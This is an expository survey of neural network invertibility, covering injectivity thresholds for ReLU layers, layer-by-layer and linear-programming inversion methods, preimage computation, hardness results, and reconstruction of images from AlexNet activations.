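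The construction also works in trained networks. Puthawala and colleagues modified DCGAN, a network that generates images from 256 random numbers, by making half the filters in its convolutional layers negative multiples of the other half. They trained the original and modified versions on two collections of face photographs. On a standard image-quality score, where lower is better, the modified network did better on one collection (39.3 against 50.6) and worse on the other (61.2 against 47.2). They also trained a second network to recover the 256 numbers from the images. On both collections, the distribution of the recovered numbers was much closer to the true one with the modified generator. This is encouraging but indirect evidence of recovery, because two distributions can match even if individual recoveries are wrong.

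### Random weights: one input or all inputs

Training usually starts from random weights. With Gaussian weights and zero biases, each neuron is active with probability 1/2 at any fixed nonzero input, independently of the others, as Xie (2026) notes in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*. A layer with slightly more than 2n outputs will therefore usually have at least n active neurons at that input. Any n random rows are linearly independent with probability 1, so the active neurons' outputs determine the input. Lei and colleagues use this fact in their guarantee for random layers with m ≥ 2.1n outputs.

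The same noise formula gives an expected squared error of σ² · n/(k − n − 1) when the input is recovered from the equations of the k active neurons alone, as long as the noise is too weak to change which neurons are active. Since k is about m/2, a random ReLU layer needs about twice as many neurons as a layer with an injective activation function for equally accurate recovery of a typical input.

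An input chosen after looking at the weights can be much harder to recover. Puthawala and colleagues chose the input x₀ that points opposite to the average direction of the rows. Because each row contributes to that average, its pre-activation at x₀ shifts down by about √(n/m) standard deviations. The share of active neurons is then roughly Φ(−√(n/m)) rather than one half. For m = 2.1n, this gives about 0.51n active neurons, about half of the n that recovery requires. The count reaches n only when m is about 3.4n, and in their simulations it took about 3.5n.

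They illustrated this with MNIST digits as inputs to a layer with 2.1 outputs per input coordinate. The layer's output determined each digit they picked, but as they moved from a digit towards x₀, they reached inputs that had the same output as infinitely many others. The vector x₀ looks nothing like a digit, so a layer's output can determine every image it would be given in practice even though the layer is not injective.

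### The threshold for Gaussian weights

For Gaussian weights, any n rows are linearly independent, so checking the spanning condition only requires counting active neurons. The layer is injective if at least n neurons are active in every direction. The smallest count over all directions is hard to find when n is large.

Puthawala and colleagues proved that as n grows with m/n fixed, the probability of injectivity tends to 0 if m/n is at most 3.3 and to 1 if it is at least 10.5. Later work lowered the upper bound to 9.091. Clum, Paleka, Bandeira and Mixon then conjectured a sharp threshold at about 8.34. Their calculation used the average Euler characteristic of the set of directions with too few active neurons. This number describes the set's shape and is easier to compute than the probability that such a direction exists.

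*Injectivity of ReLU networks* (Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues, 2024) refuted that conjecture by proving that layers with more than about 7.65 outputs per input are injective with probability tending to 1. Between 7.65 and 8.34 outputs per input, the set of bad directions is usually empty but its average Euler characteristic is exponentially large, so rare weight matrices must dominate the average.

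They also predicted the true threshold. If we treat the number of active neurons in a direction as its energy, the worst direction is the one with the lowest energy, and the problem becomes a model physicists already knew, the spherical perceptron. The replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, then gives a threshold of about 6.698.

In October 2026 Xie proved that a sharp threshold exists and that the formula behind this prediction is correct. The probability of injectivity tends to 0 for any fixed ratio below the threshold and to 1 for any fixed ratio above it. Xie also proved that the threshold is at least 4 and less than 7.

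The lower bound follows from counting active neurons. If we take slightly fewer than 2n of the rows, there is very likely a direction in which all of them are inactive. The remaining rows are independent of that direction, so about half of them are active in it. With 4n rows in total, about n neurons are active, and with fewer rows, too few are active to recover the input.

The main proof replaces the minimum with a soft minimum, an average over all directions that gives much more weight to those with few active neurons. Xie proves the physicists' formula for this average by bounding it from above and below. The worst directions could still have too little effect on the average if they filled too small a part of the sphere, so a separate argument shows that the nearly worst directions always fill enough of it to affect the average.

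For the upper bound of 7, a program used exact fractions to check one approximate solution of the formula. More refined approximations give 6.716, 6.700, 6.699 and finally 6.698, but these were computed with ordinary floating-point numbers, so they are numerical evidence, not proof. The proof does not establish what happens exactly at the threshold or give the probability of injectivity for a layer of a particular size.

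If the weights are not random, the ratio m/n alone does not determine whether a layer's input can be recovered. For example, if every weight in a zero-bias layer is positive, the inputs (−1, −1) and (−2, −2) both give only zeros, even with a million neurons. Training could move the weights towards such an arrangement or towards the opposite pairs that need only 2n outputs, so the threshold of 6.698 applies to a layer before training.

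### Biases and bounded inputs

Haider and colleagues extend the theorem to layers with biases and to restricted sets of inputs. A layer is injective on a ball or on the whole input space exactly when the rows with z ≥ 0 span the input space at every input in that set. Here z now includes the bias.

Adding biases does not reduce the minimum of 2n outputs when the input can be any point in the space. Far enough from the origin, the biases are negligible compared with the weighted sums, so the argument with x and −x still applies.

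Fewer outputs can be enough when the inputs are limited to a ball. The three rows at 120 degrees, with a bias of 0.5 for each neuron, are an example. The rows add up to zero, so the three weighted sums do too. If two of them were below −0.5, the third would be above 1, which is impossible for an input of length at most 1. So at least two neurons always have z ≥ 0, and any two of these rows span the plane. The layer is therefore injective on the unit disc with three neurons for two inputs, even though ReLU still changes some pre-activations, such as the first one at (0, −1), which goes from −0.5 to 0.

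Two neurons would be enough if each had a row of length 1 and a bias of 1, but then no pre-activation would be negative on the disc, so ReLU would change nothing. Without biases, limiting the inputs to a ball around the origin does not help. Shrinking an input changes none of the signs, so if there is a collision anywhere, there is also one close to the origin.

This suggests a way to test a layer in which every set of n rows is independent. The test finds the lowest value that the nth-largest weighted sum takes over all inputs in the ball. A bias shared by all neurons makes the layer injective if it raises that value to at least zero. For the rows at 120 degrees, the second-largest sum can fall to −0.5, so the bias must be at least 0.5. Haider and colleagues estimate the lowest value by sampling inputs, which may miss the true minimum and so suggest too small a bias.

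The shape of the input set matters too. With zero biases, the rows at 120 degrees satisfy the spanning condition at both (0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, 0.866), because at each point one pre-activation is positive and another is exactly zero. Yet both points give the same output, (0.866, 0, 0). The proof of the theorem uses the point halfway between two inputs, and here that point, (0, 0.866), violates the condition. A set of real images has gaps like this between its members, so the condition has to hold on some convex or open set that contains the images, not just at the images themselves.

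Puthawala and colleagues give a simpler rule for biases: discard the rows with negative biases and test the others as if their biases were zero. A layer can fail this test and still be injective, although they present the test as exact. For example, a layer with one input, weights 1 and −1, and biases 1 and −1 outputs ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(−x − 1). Their difference is x + 1, so the layer is injective. The test discards the second neuron and sets the first neuron's bias to zero, which leaves only ReLU(x), and ReLU(x) is not injective.

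### How much an injective ReLU layer can magnify errors

Different inputs activate different sets of neurons, and the weights of each set form a smaller matrix. Let s be the smallest singular value of any of these matrices. Freeman and Haider (2025) prove in *Optimal lower Lipschitz bounds for ReLU layers, saturation, and phase retrieval* that the Lipschitz constant of the inverse is between 1/s and 2/s for any injective ReLU layer, with or without biases. The earlier upper bound, from Puthawala and colleagues, was √(2m)/s, where m is the number of outputs. For a layer with 1,000 outputs, that is about 45/s, so the new bound is more than 20 times smaller.

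The constant can be larger than 1/s because two inputs may have different active neurons. For example, a layer with one input x can have two outputs, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Each active set is a single row of length 1, so s = 1. The inputs 1 and −1 are 2 apart, but their outputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are only 1.41 apart. The inverse stretches that distance by a factor of 1.41, which is larger than 1/s = 1.

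For Gaussian weights just above the threshold, s is probably very small, because the worst direction has barely n active neurons and nearly square random matrices tend to be ill-conditioned. A layer with 6.8 outputs per input is very likely injective for large n, but recovering every input stably would need more outputs. Maillard and colleagues list the size of the inverse's Lipschitz constant for random layers as an open problem.

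Extra neurons also help leaky ReLU. Its layers are injective whenever W has rank n, but recovery can depend on negative outputs, and inverting these multiplies their errors by 1/a, where a is the slope for negative inputs. If the rows of W meet the spanning condition, the positive outputs are enough for recovery, and the bound from Puthawala and colleagues applies however small a is.

### Checking a particular layer

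After training, the weights are known, so the spanning theorem could in principle settle whether the layer is injective. This is difficult in practice because a layer with m neurons can have up to 2^m patterns of activity, or roughly m^n if the input dimension n is small, and the layer is not injective if even one of them fails the spanning condition.

Froese and colleagues proved that the problem stays coNP-complete even if every neuron has zero bias and at most two nonzero weights. Their proof turns a question about graphs into a question about a layer. Each input is a number attached to a point, one extra point is fixed at 0, and each neuron is an arrow between two points. The neuron outputs the difference between the two numbers if the arrow points from the smaller to the larger, and 0 otherwise. All the numbers can be recovered only if the active arrows connect all the points, whatever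 order the numbers are in. Deciding whether some order leaves points disconnected is NP-hard.

Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that searches for failures and whose running time is (n + 1)^n times a polynomial, where n is the number of inputs. In each region of the input space it examines, the algorithm finds at most n + 1 neurons, at least one of which must be active, and tries each. Every step adds an independent row, so after n steps the rows span the space. There are at most 64 branches for three inputs, about 26 billion for ten, and about 10^200 for a hundred, so the running time depends much more on the number of inputs than on the number of neurons.

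Like the other worst-case results, this one does not show that trained layers are hard to check. Testing injectivity over the whole input space may not be useful either, since any ReLU layer with fewer than 2n outputs fails, even if the only inputs that collide never occur. Finding out whether training moves a layer towards or away from injectivity requires experiments.

### Must the width double at every layer?

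Badger (2022) argues in *Depth and Representation in Vision Models* that every ReLU layer must be wider than the one before for the network to keep all the information about its input. Before training, about half of each layer's pre-activations are negative, so only half of its outputs are useful. To have as many useful outputs as inputs, each layer must be twice as wide as the one before. After ten layers, the network would be 1,024 times as wide as its input.

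For the first layer, this agrees with the count for a typical input. Applying it again to the second layer is a mistake, because that layer's 2n inputs are all computed from the same n numbers, so near a given input there are still only n unknowns. A second random layer with 2n neurons has about n active ones, which give about n equations for those n unknowns. By Badger's own way of counting, a constant width of slightly more than 2n is enough.

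Puthawala and colleagues give a simple counterexample in which an injective ReLU layer with 2n outputs is followed by any number of ReLU layers of the same width, each with the identity as its weight matrix. The inputs to these later layers are never negative, so each neuron copies one input and the layers lose no information, as when a ReLU follows a sigmoid.

They also prove a more general result, in which the later layers actually transform the data. Each injective ReLU block may widen the data, and a random matrix with no activation function then narrows it again. The whole network is injective with probability 1 as long as the data has at least 2n + 1 numbers after each narrowing. The width therefore has to double only once between the input and the output, plus one extra number.

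The 2n + 1 comes from counting dimensions. An injective network turns n inputs into an n-dimensional surface in a larger space. A projection that removes one direction merges two points of the surface only if the line between them runs in that direction. Choosing each point takes n numbers, so the directions of these lines form a family of at most 2n dimensions. All the directions in an N-dimensional space form a family of N − 1 dimensions. If N is greater than 2n + 1, we can therefore remove almost any direction without merging points, and we can repeat this until N = 2n + 1.

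This guarantees that different inputs produce different outputs, but those outputs may be very close together. For a related network, Puthawala and colleagues give a minimum separation that contains a small tolerance raised to the power n. With a hundred input values, that separation could be far below a computer's rounding error.

*Deep ReLU networks* (Stojnic, 2024) calculates upper bounds on the width at which a network with Gaussian weights in every layer becomes injective for all inputs. The table compares these bounds with the widths from repeated doubling and from multiplying the one-layer threshold by itself. Each figure is the number of outputs of the last layer divided by the number of inputs to the network.

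| Number of layers | Doubling at every layer | One-layer threshold (6.7) at every layer | Upper bound by Stojnic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.7 | 6.70 |
| 2 | 4 | 45 | 8.27 |
| 3 | 8 | 301 | 9.49 |
| 4 | 16 | 2,015 | 10.12 |

Most of the widening happens in the first layer. The second needs to be only 23% wider than the first, the third 15% wider than the second, and the fourth 7% wider than the third. The doubling column starts lower than the other two because it concerns a typical input rather than all inputs at once, but by the fourth layer it is higher than the upper bound. Xie notes that the one-layer figure of 6.70 depends on assumptions nobody had verified for this problem, although Xie's own numerical results agree with the figure. Maillard and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a final width proportional to L log L is enough for L layers, which also grows much more slowly than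 doubling.

Badger adds that trained networks rarely have the same share of inactive neurons at every layer, and that a constant width is enough if all the activations are positive. Both points further weaken the doubling rule. The number of active neurons at each layer of a trained network has to be measured, and even a large number doesn't guarantee recovery unless their rows are independent.

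## Tests of layer-by-layer inversion on small networks

The obvious way to run a network backwards is to start from the output and undo one layer at a time. Each layer takes four steps:

1. Apply the inverse of the activation function to each output.
2. Subtract the biases.
3. Multiply by the pseudoinverse of the weight matrix.
4. If the matrix has a null space, add a vector from it.

The result is a candidate for the previous layer's activations, and the same steps then apply to that layer.

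Suppose a network has two inputs, two sigmoid hidden neurons and one sigmoid output neuron. The hidden neurons have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) and no biases, and the output neuron has weights (1, −1) and a bias of 1. The input (1, 2) gives hidden pre-activations of 3 and −1, hidden activations of 0.953 and 0.269, and an output of 0.8434.

To recover the hidden layer, we invert the sigmoid, which turns 0.8434 into 1.684, and subtract the bias, which leaves 0.684. This is the difference between the two hidden activations. The shortest vector with that difference is (0.342, −0.342), so the pseudoinverse returns it. The procedure then fails because a sigmoid never outputs a negative number. The failure comes from the pseudoinverse, which doesn't restrict its answer to the sigmoid's range, and not from noise or rounding.

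Adding a vector from the null space solves this problem. It adds the same number t to both hidden activations, which leaves their difference unchanged, and both end up between 0 and 1 if t is between 0.342 and 0.658. With t = 0.5 they are 0.842 and 0.158, which gives the input (0, 1.672). This input produces the same output as (1, 2), 0.8434. To recover (1, 2) we would need t ≈ 0.611, but the output contains no information about t.

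Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, note that infinitely many inputs usually produce the same output. They therefore search for a particular input, such as the one nearest to a chosen point or the one with the smallest or largest value of a certain coordinate. The smallest and largest values bound what that coordinate could have been, given the output. In the example, x₁ could be any number, but x₂ must be at least 1.672. For larger networks this is a nonconvex optimisation problem, so a solver may stop at a local optimum and give too narrow a range.

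Errors compound from layer to layer, even when every weight matrix is square and invertible and so has no null space. Inverting a sigmoid multiplies an error by at least 4, and inverting a matrix divides it by at most the matrix's largest singular value, s. Inverting each layer therefore multiplies an error in the output by at least 4/s. If s is 2 in every layer, the error grows by a factor of at least 64 after six layers and 1,024 after ten.

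### Rossen's formula for sigmoid networks

Rossen (1990), in *Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks*, wrote the procedure as a single formula for networks with one hidden layer. The networks have no biases, and their activation function σ is a sigmoid stretched to run from −1 to 1. For an output y, the formula is

x = W₁⁺ σ⁻¹(W₂⁺ σ⁻¹(y)),

where W₁ and W₂ are the two weight matrices and ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse. Earlier methods started from some input and adjusted it repeatedly until the output matched. The formula needs no such search. It also gives the null space of W₁, and Rossen suggests adding a vector from that space to turn an unphysical input into a more suitable one.

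The main difficulty is again the range of σ. Rossen warns that if the singular values of W₂ differ by much more than a factor of ten, small random changes to the output will often push the hidden activations outside the interval from −1 to 1. For example, if one singular value is 0.05, an error of 0.05 in the corresponding direction moves the hidden activations by 1, which is half the width of the interval.

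Rossen also gives a condition meant to guarantee that the recovered input reproduces the output, but it is not sufficient. The condition is that the network has at least as many inputs as outputs and that the rank of W₁ is at least the rank of W₂. A counterexample is a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and one output neuron with weights (1, 1, 1). The ranks are 2 and 1, so the condition holds. For the output 0.422, the formula returns the input (0.413, 0.413), which gives 0.379, although the input (0.470, 0.470) gives 0.422.

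The formula fails here because it makes all three hidden pre-activations equal, while in the network the third is always the sum of the other two. It would work if the hidden activations stayed in range and the rows of each weight matrix were linearly independent, which requires that no layer be wider than the one before. Rossen reports no numerical tests, so the paper does not show how often the formula works on trained networks.

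Estimating the activations of all the layers together avoids such conflicts, because the hidden values must be consistent with the layers on both sides. *A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches* (2025) describes such a method, with a convergence proof that does not require a differentiable activation function. The method is regularised, which makes the answer more stable by favouring some inputs over others, but the favoured input may not be the original.

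### Digit classifiers with SELU

Pattichis and colleagues chose SELU for their digit classifiers because it is invertible. The networks with one, two and six layers classified 91.5%, 95.4% and 96.9% of the validation images correctly. Their inversion procedure starts from made-up class probabilities, so it first inverts softmax, the function that turns the ten class scores into probabilities. It then works back through the layers and stops with an error message if the numbers grow too large. Finally, it checks the generated image by running it forward through the network.

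This last check matters because cutting off small singular values makes the inverse only approximate. The images shown passed it, scoring at least 0.9 for the chosen digit and at most 0.1 for every other digit. Only the images from the one-layer network looked a little like digits, although the deeper networks were more accurate. Some of the noise in the other images comes from the random null-space vectors.

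The procedure can miss images that have the given class probabilities, although Pattichis and colleagues write that it generates all of them. Adding the same number to all ten scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the procedure always picks the scores that average zero. It therefore never generates an image whose scores average 1, for example.

They ran a separate test on two vision transformers, ViT-tiny and DINOv3-Base, after training them further on the same digits. They started from a random image and used Levenberg–Marquardt, a root-finding method that calculates how the output depends on each pixel and then corrects the image, for up to 30 rounds. The resulting images again looked like noise and scored at least 0.9. Since this method treats the network as a single function and doesn't invert individual layers, the test provides no evidence on whether a transformer's layers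 can be inverted one by one.

None of these tests had an original image to recover. If we had one and knew its ten scores in a one-layer classifier exactly, the pseudoinverse would return only the part of the image that lies in the ten-dimensional space spanned by the weight rows. For an image pointing in a random direction, that part has on average 10/784, or 1.3%, of the squared length. The pseudoinverse might recover more of a real digit, because training shapes the weights to respond to digits, but the scores contain no information about the other 774 dimensions. The recovered input would still pass the forward check, so a test of recovery has to compare it with the original image.

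### Linear programming for ReLU

Pattichis and colleagues plan to use linear programming to extend their work to ReLU. Lei and colleagues had already used this method in a 2019 study of generators, which are networks that turn a short list of random numbers (the latent vector) into an image.

Their linear program for one layer has an equation for each active neuron and an inequality for each inactive one. If the outputs contain errors of at most ε, these constraints have to be looser. For an output y above ε, the pre-activation may be anywhere from y − ε to y + ε. For a smaller output, it only has to be at most y + ε. If ε is unknown, the algorithm starts with a small guess and raises it until some input satisfies all the constraints.

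With several layers, layer-by-layer inversion needs a unique answer at each layer. Otherwise, the linear program may return hidden activations that the earlier layers cannot produce. Lei and colleagues show that random layers with at least 2.1 outputs per input give a unique answer at any fixed input, so solving layer by layer recovers the latent vector exactly. The probability of failure shrinks exponentially with the length of the latent vector. Lei and colleagues call such layers injective, but a large random layer needs about 6.7 outputs per input to be injective.

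Noise weakens the guarantee. If each layer is at least five times as wide as the one before, the largest error in the recovered vector is at most (2/c)^d times ε for d layers, where c is an unspecified constant between 0 and 2. If c were 1, the bound would be 4ε for two layers and 1,024ε for ten. The noise must also be small enough that the active neurons remain recognisable, and the theorem's noise limit shrinks as layers are added.

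Their experiments measured how close the recovered latent vector was to the true one. The first used random networks with k inputs, 250 hidden neurons and 600 outputs, without noise. Linear programming succeeded in all 200 runs for every k up to about 109. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a guess to reduce the error in the output, failed in every run with k of 60 or more. For k between 60 and about 109, linear programming found the unique input, so gradient descent failed because of its search rather than missing information.

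Counting active neurons predicts roughly where linear programming stops working. Each hidden neuron is active with probability 1/2, so on average 125 are active, with a standard deviation of about 8. Fewer than 100 are active in less than one network in a thousand, but fewer than 109 are active in about 2% of networks, which leaves too few equations for recovery.

Lei and colleagues also tested a generator trained on MNIST, with 20 latent numbers, 60 hidden neurons and 784 pixels. Even with noise, linear programming recovered the latent vector accurately most of the time, while gradient descent usually got stuck. This is evidence from a trained network, but they chose the architecture to suit the method. A generated digit has only about 70 to 100 nonzero pixels, each of which gives one equation for the hidden layer, so they kept that layer at 60 neurons. With 200, there would have been fewer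 equations than unknowns.

### From random weights to trained ones

Aberdam, Simon and Elad (2020) object in *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* that real generators often violate these assumptions. The weights are not Gaussian, the layers may not widen enough, and the last activation function is often tanh. Their inversion method, unlike the previous one, uses the fact that many of the hidden activations to be recovered are zero.

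For example, suppose a layer has three inputs and two outputs, with weights (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and both pre-activations are 2. Infinitely many input vectors produce these values, and the pseudoinverse returns (0.67, 0.67, 1.33). But if we know that only one of the three inputs is nonzero, the vector must be (0, 0, 2).

Two lists of activations with at most s nonzero entries each differ in at most 2s places. If every 2s columns of the weight matrix are linearly independent, two different lists of this kind cannot produce the same pre-activations. With random weights, this requires at least 2s equations, and only the active neurons of the next layer provide them. So recovery is possible if the number of active neurons at least doubles from one layer to the next, until the last layer, where tanh lets every output provide an equation. The layers can even get narrower. A less sparse list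 could still give the same output, so the result relies on knowing in advance how sparse the right answer is.

To find the sparse solution, Aberdam and colleagues minimise the sum of the absolute values of the entries together with the error. In the example, this sum is 2 for (0, 0, 2) and 2.67 for the pseudoinverse's answer. They prove that this approach recovers the latent vector of a trained generator if the activations are sparse enough and the columns of the weight matrices are not too similar. With noise, their error bound grows by a factor of about 4.2√s at each hidden layer, where s is the number of active neurons and the relevant columns have length 1. For 100 active neurons, that is a factor of 42 per layer, though actual errors may be much smaller. In their experiments on trained generators, a more refined version did better than gradient descent for both clean and damaged images.

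Training can change how many neurons are active and whether their weight rows are linearly independent. If only 5% of the neurons are active, a layer with n inputs needs 20n neurons to provide n equations. But sparse activations in the previous layer reduce the number of equations needed. Experiments with random weights don't show either effect, so they can make trained networks look easier or harder to invert than they are.

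Tests on small networks also give little evidence about how well recovery works in deep ones. If errors triple at each layer, a two-layer network multiplies them by only 9, and recovery looks stable. Over 50 layers the factor would be about 7 × 10²³, so rounding errors alone would ruin the recovery in any common number format. A method that handles 20 latent numbers may also be much too slow for the thousands of numbers in a layer of a large network.

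### Computing every possible input

When the input is not unique, we can try to describe the whole preimage instead of picking one point from it. Carlsson, Azizpour and colleagues (2017), in *The Preimage of Rectifier Network Activities*, give a procedure for this, and Carlsson (2019), in *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks*, explains it for a layer with as many outputs as inputs and an invertible weight matrix. The preimage of an output y is the set of points

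x* + α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + …, with every α at least 0.

Each zero output contributes one term. The point x* is the input whose pre-activations equal y. Moving along eᵢ lowers the ith pre-activation and leaves the others unchanged, so the ReLU output does not change. *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers* (2023) gives a similar description.

The layer from the earlier example has pre-activations x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and its output is (4, 0). Here x* is (2, 2) and the direction for the second neuron is (−0.5, 0.5), scaled so that α is the size of the negative number that ReLU removed. The original input was (1, 3), with pre-activations (4, −2), so α = 2, and (2, 2) + 2(−0.5, 0.5) gives (1, 3).

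If x is itself the output of a ReLU layer, it cannot have negative entries, which shortens the half-line to the segment from (2, 2) to (0, 4). Suppose the earlier layer has the same weights, with input u. Every point on the segment except (0, 4) has two positive entries, so it comes from a single u. These inputs form the segment from (2, 0) up to but not including (2, −2). The endpoint (0, 4) contains a zero, so it comes from a whole half-line of inputs, starting at (2, −2) and running in the direction (−1, −1).

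The preimage through both layers is therefore a bent line. The inputs (2, 0) and (1, −3) both give (4, 0), but the point halfway between them gives (3, 0). Lei and colleagues give a similar example. A linear program can only describe convex sets, so a single one no longer covers all the solutions.

*The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) applies the same idea to sets of outputs. Its worked example starts with all the outputs that a small classifier assigns to one of two classes and works back to the corresponding inputs. Undoing a ReLU layer with d neurons can split a set into as many as 2^d pieces, one for each choice of which outputs are zero.

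Carlsson calls the preimage of a fully connected layer intractable because computing it takes time exponential in the number of dimensions. A linear program can still find one point in a single layer's preimage quickly, because a short list of equations and inequalities describes it. Listing all its corners can take exponentially long. For example, a cube in d dimensions has 2^d corners, although 2d inequalities are enough to define it.

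For larger networks, current tools give approximate results. In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) replace each ReLU whose state is uncertain with linear upper and lower bounds. Where the bounds are too loose, they split the problem into two cases, with the neuron active in one and inactive in the other. Their program, PREMAP2, produces either a region in which every input has the desired output or a region that contains all such inputs. The second kind is more relevant to recovery because it must contain the original input. PREMAP2 handles convolutional image networks, but on limited tasks, such as finding which contents of a small patch leave the classification unchanged when the rest of the image is known.

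### When the input exists but is hard to find

The hardness result for four-layer networks comes from encoding a logical formula as a network, with each variable equal to 1 for true and −1 for false. The clause "A or B or not C" becomes the neuron ReLU(−a − b + c − 2), which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The neurons for all clauses add up to 0 exactly when the whole formula is true, so finding an input with output 0 means finding values that make the formula true. Because inputs can be any real numbers, the extra layers limit each one to the range from −1 to 1, and a second output adds up the absolute values. That sum can equal the number of variables only if every value is exactly 1 or −1.

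The problem remains hard even when a small error in the output is allowed. *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* shows that it can also take exponential time to decide whether any input produces an output within a certain distance of a target, again under standard assumptions about logical formulas. This holds for Euclidean distance and for the sum of absolute differences.

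These results are about deciding whether an input exists. In a recovery problem, we already know that one does, but that doesn't make it easy to find in the worst case. Suppose an algorithm could quickly find an input whenever there is one. We could run it on the network for any formula, stop it at its time limit and check its answer. We would then quickly know whether the formula has a solution.

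It is less clear how hard it is to tell whether the output determines the input. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, considers the problem of deciding whether all inputs with outputs in a given region lie within a given distance of each other, which is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. However, the proof relies on regions that may contain no outputs, and Wurm leaves open whether the problem is still hard when at least one input is known to have its output in the region.

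A puzzle by the trading firm Jane Street is a practical example of a hard search. The firm published a ReLU network with all its weights and challenged readers to work out what it did. The network output 0 for almost every text typed into it. According to *jane street puzzle blog* (2026), it has 2,721 linear layers and 55 inputs, one for each character. The designers built the network by hand instead of training it, so all its weights are integers.

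A student named Alex began with the last two layers. They compare 16 numbers with 16 stored ones, using

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1).

For integers, this is 1 if v equals the stored number x and 0 otherwise. The last neuron adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so its output is 1 only if all 16 numbers match. The last layers therefore show exactly which activations are needed, and the remaining task is to find a text that produces them.

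Alex wrote the network as an integer program, which is a linear program with some variables limited to whole numbers, and added a variable for each ReLU to record whether its pre-activation was negative. The solver did not finish. Many neurons only copied a value or duplicated another neuron, so Alex merged them, which cut the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000. The solver still did not finish. Alex then worked out the range of values each neuron could take and switched to a solver for logical formulas. After a day, the new solver had reduced 200,000 variables to 20,000, then stopped making progress.

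The solvers stalled because the layers compute MD5, a hash function that turns any text into 16 bytes and is meant to be hard to reverse. Alex guessed that it was a hash function after noticing that the layer widths repeated 32 times, and confirmed this by comparing the network's activations with the hashes of known texts. Jane Street had hinted that the answer was two lowercase English words separated by a space. Trying all pairs from a list of 10,000 common words failed, but a longer list contained the answer.

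The stored hash alone does not determine the text. There are about 5.6 million times as many strings of 32 lowercase letters as MD5 hashes, so many strings must share a hash. With the hint, the answer is almost certainly unique, because even 10 billion word pairs are very few compared with 3.4 × 10³⁸ hashes. The hint also made the search short enough to finish.

If the answer had instead been 20 random lowercase letters, and the hint had said so, the chance that another such string had the same hash would have been less than one in a billion. The hash would almost certainly have determined the answer, but there would have been about 2 × 10²⁸ strings to try.

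## What trained image classifiers keep and lose

Image classifiers can lose information in other ways besides ReLU. Many are convolutional networks, in which each neuron takes its inputs from a small patch of the image and neurons at different positions share the same weights. Max-pooling steps then keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and the last layers reduce everything to one score per class. Training also leads the network to discard details that rarely help with classification, such as the colour of the wall behind a dog.

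AlexNet, an influential ReLU classifier from 2012, shows how these losses overlap. Its first layer turns 154,587 pixel values into 290,400 activations, or 1.88 per input, but a ReLU layer must have at least two per input to be injective. Max-pooling then reduces the activations to 69,984. A continuous function cannot turn 154,587 freely varying numbers into 69,984 without giving some different inputs the same output, so from there on AlexNet would not be injective even with a sigmoid or leaky ReLU. Photographs are a tiny part of all possible pixel arrays, though, so the layers may still give different photographs different outputs.

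### Searching for an image with the same activations

In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) recorded one layer's activations for a photograph, then adjusted random noise by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations. Because many images can produce a close match, they added a prior, which is a built-in preference for some images over others. Their prior penalised extreme pixel values and large differences between neighbouring pixels.

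They did this for all 20 steps of a close copy of AlexNet, using 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They measured the error as the distance between the activations of the new image and those of the original, expressed as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of two photographs. The table shows some of the results with a weak smoothness penalty and with one 100 times stronger.

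| Step | Number of activations | Error, weak penalty | Error, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 290,400 | 10.0% | 40.8% |
| ReLU | 290,400 | 11.3% | 45.2% |
| Max-pooling | 69,984 | 21.9% | 54.1% |
| Fifth convolution | 43,264 | 12.6% | 25.7% |
| ReLU | 43,264 | 15.6% | 20.1% |
| Max-pooling | 9,216 | 16.6% | 19.0% |
| First fully connected layer | 4,096 | 12.4% | 18.6% |
| ReLU | 4,096 | 15.8% | 18.7% |
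| Final scores | 1,000 | 5.3% | 8.5% |

With the weak penalty, the error hardly rises at the first ReLU but nearly doubles at the pooling step after it. Over the whole network, the seven ReLUs raise the error by an average of 1.0 percentage point and the three pooling steps by an average of 4.7, so pooling looks like the larger source of loss.

However, this error measures how far the search and the prior kept the result from a match, not how much information was lost. The original photograph matches its own activations perfectly at every layer, so a perfect search with no prior could always reach zero error. That is why the final scores have the lowest error even though the images recovered from them are the worst. The error even falls at two of the seven ReLUs, although a ReLU cannot add information.

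The recovered images are better evidence. Those from the convolutional layers looked like the original photograph, with more blur at each layer. Those from the fully connected layers, where every neuron receives all the activations of the previous layer, had similar parts in the wrong places. For one photograph of a flamingo, the recovered image showed several flamingos of different sizes. When Mahendran and Vedaldi weakened the prior considerably, the search still found images that closely matched the activations of the last layers, but these images barely resembled photographs. The digit classifiers of Pattichis and colleagues gave high scores to similar noise.

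### Training a decoder

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a separate decoder network to reconstruct photographs from the activations of each AlexNet layer. Training minimised squared pixel error, for which the best possible output is the average of all photographs that could have produced the activations, weighted by how likely each one is. If the decoder is close to this ideal, blur in its output shows which details the activations leave undetermined.

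The error compares pixels, so it measures how well the image was recovered, but it also depends on the recovery method. On HOG, an older hand-designed image descriptor, the decoder's error was 0.24 times the average distance between two photographs. The search by Mahendran and Vedaldi had an error of 0.63 on the same descriptor, so most of the search's error came from the method, not from missing information.

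On AlexNet, the images recovered from the convolutional layers lost only fine details. The error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. That step includes a ReLU, but it also reduces 9,216 activations to 4,096, so the doubling may not come from the ReLU.

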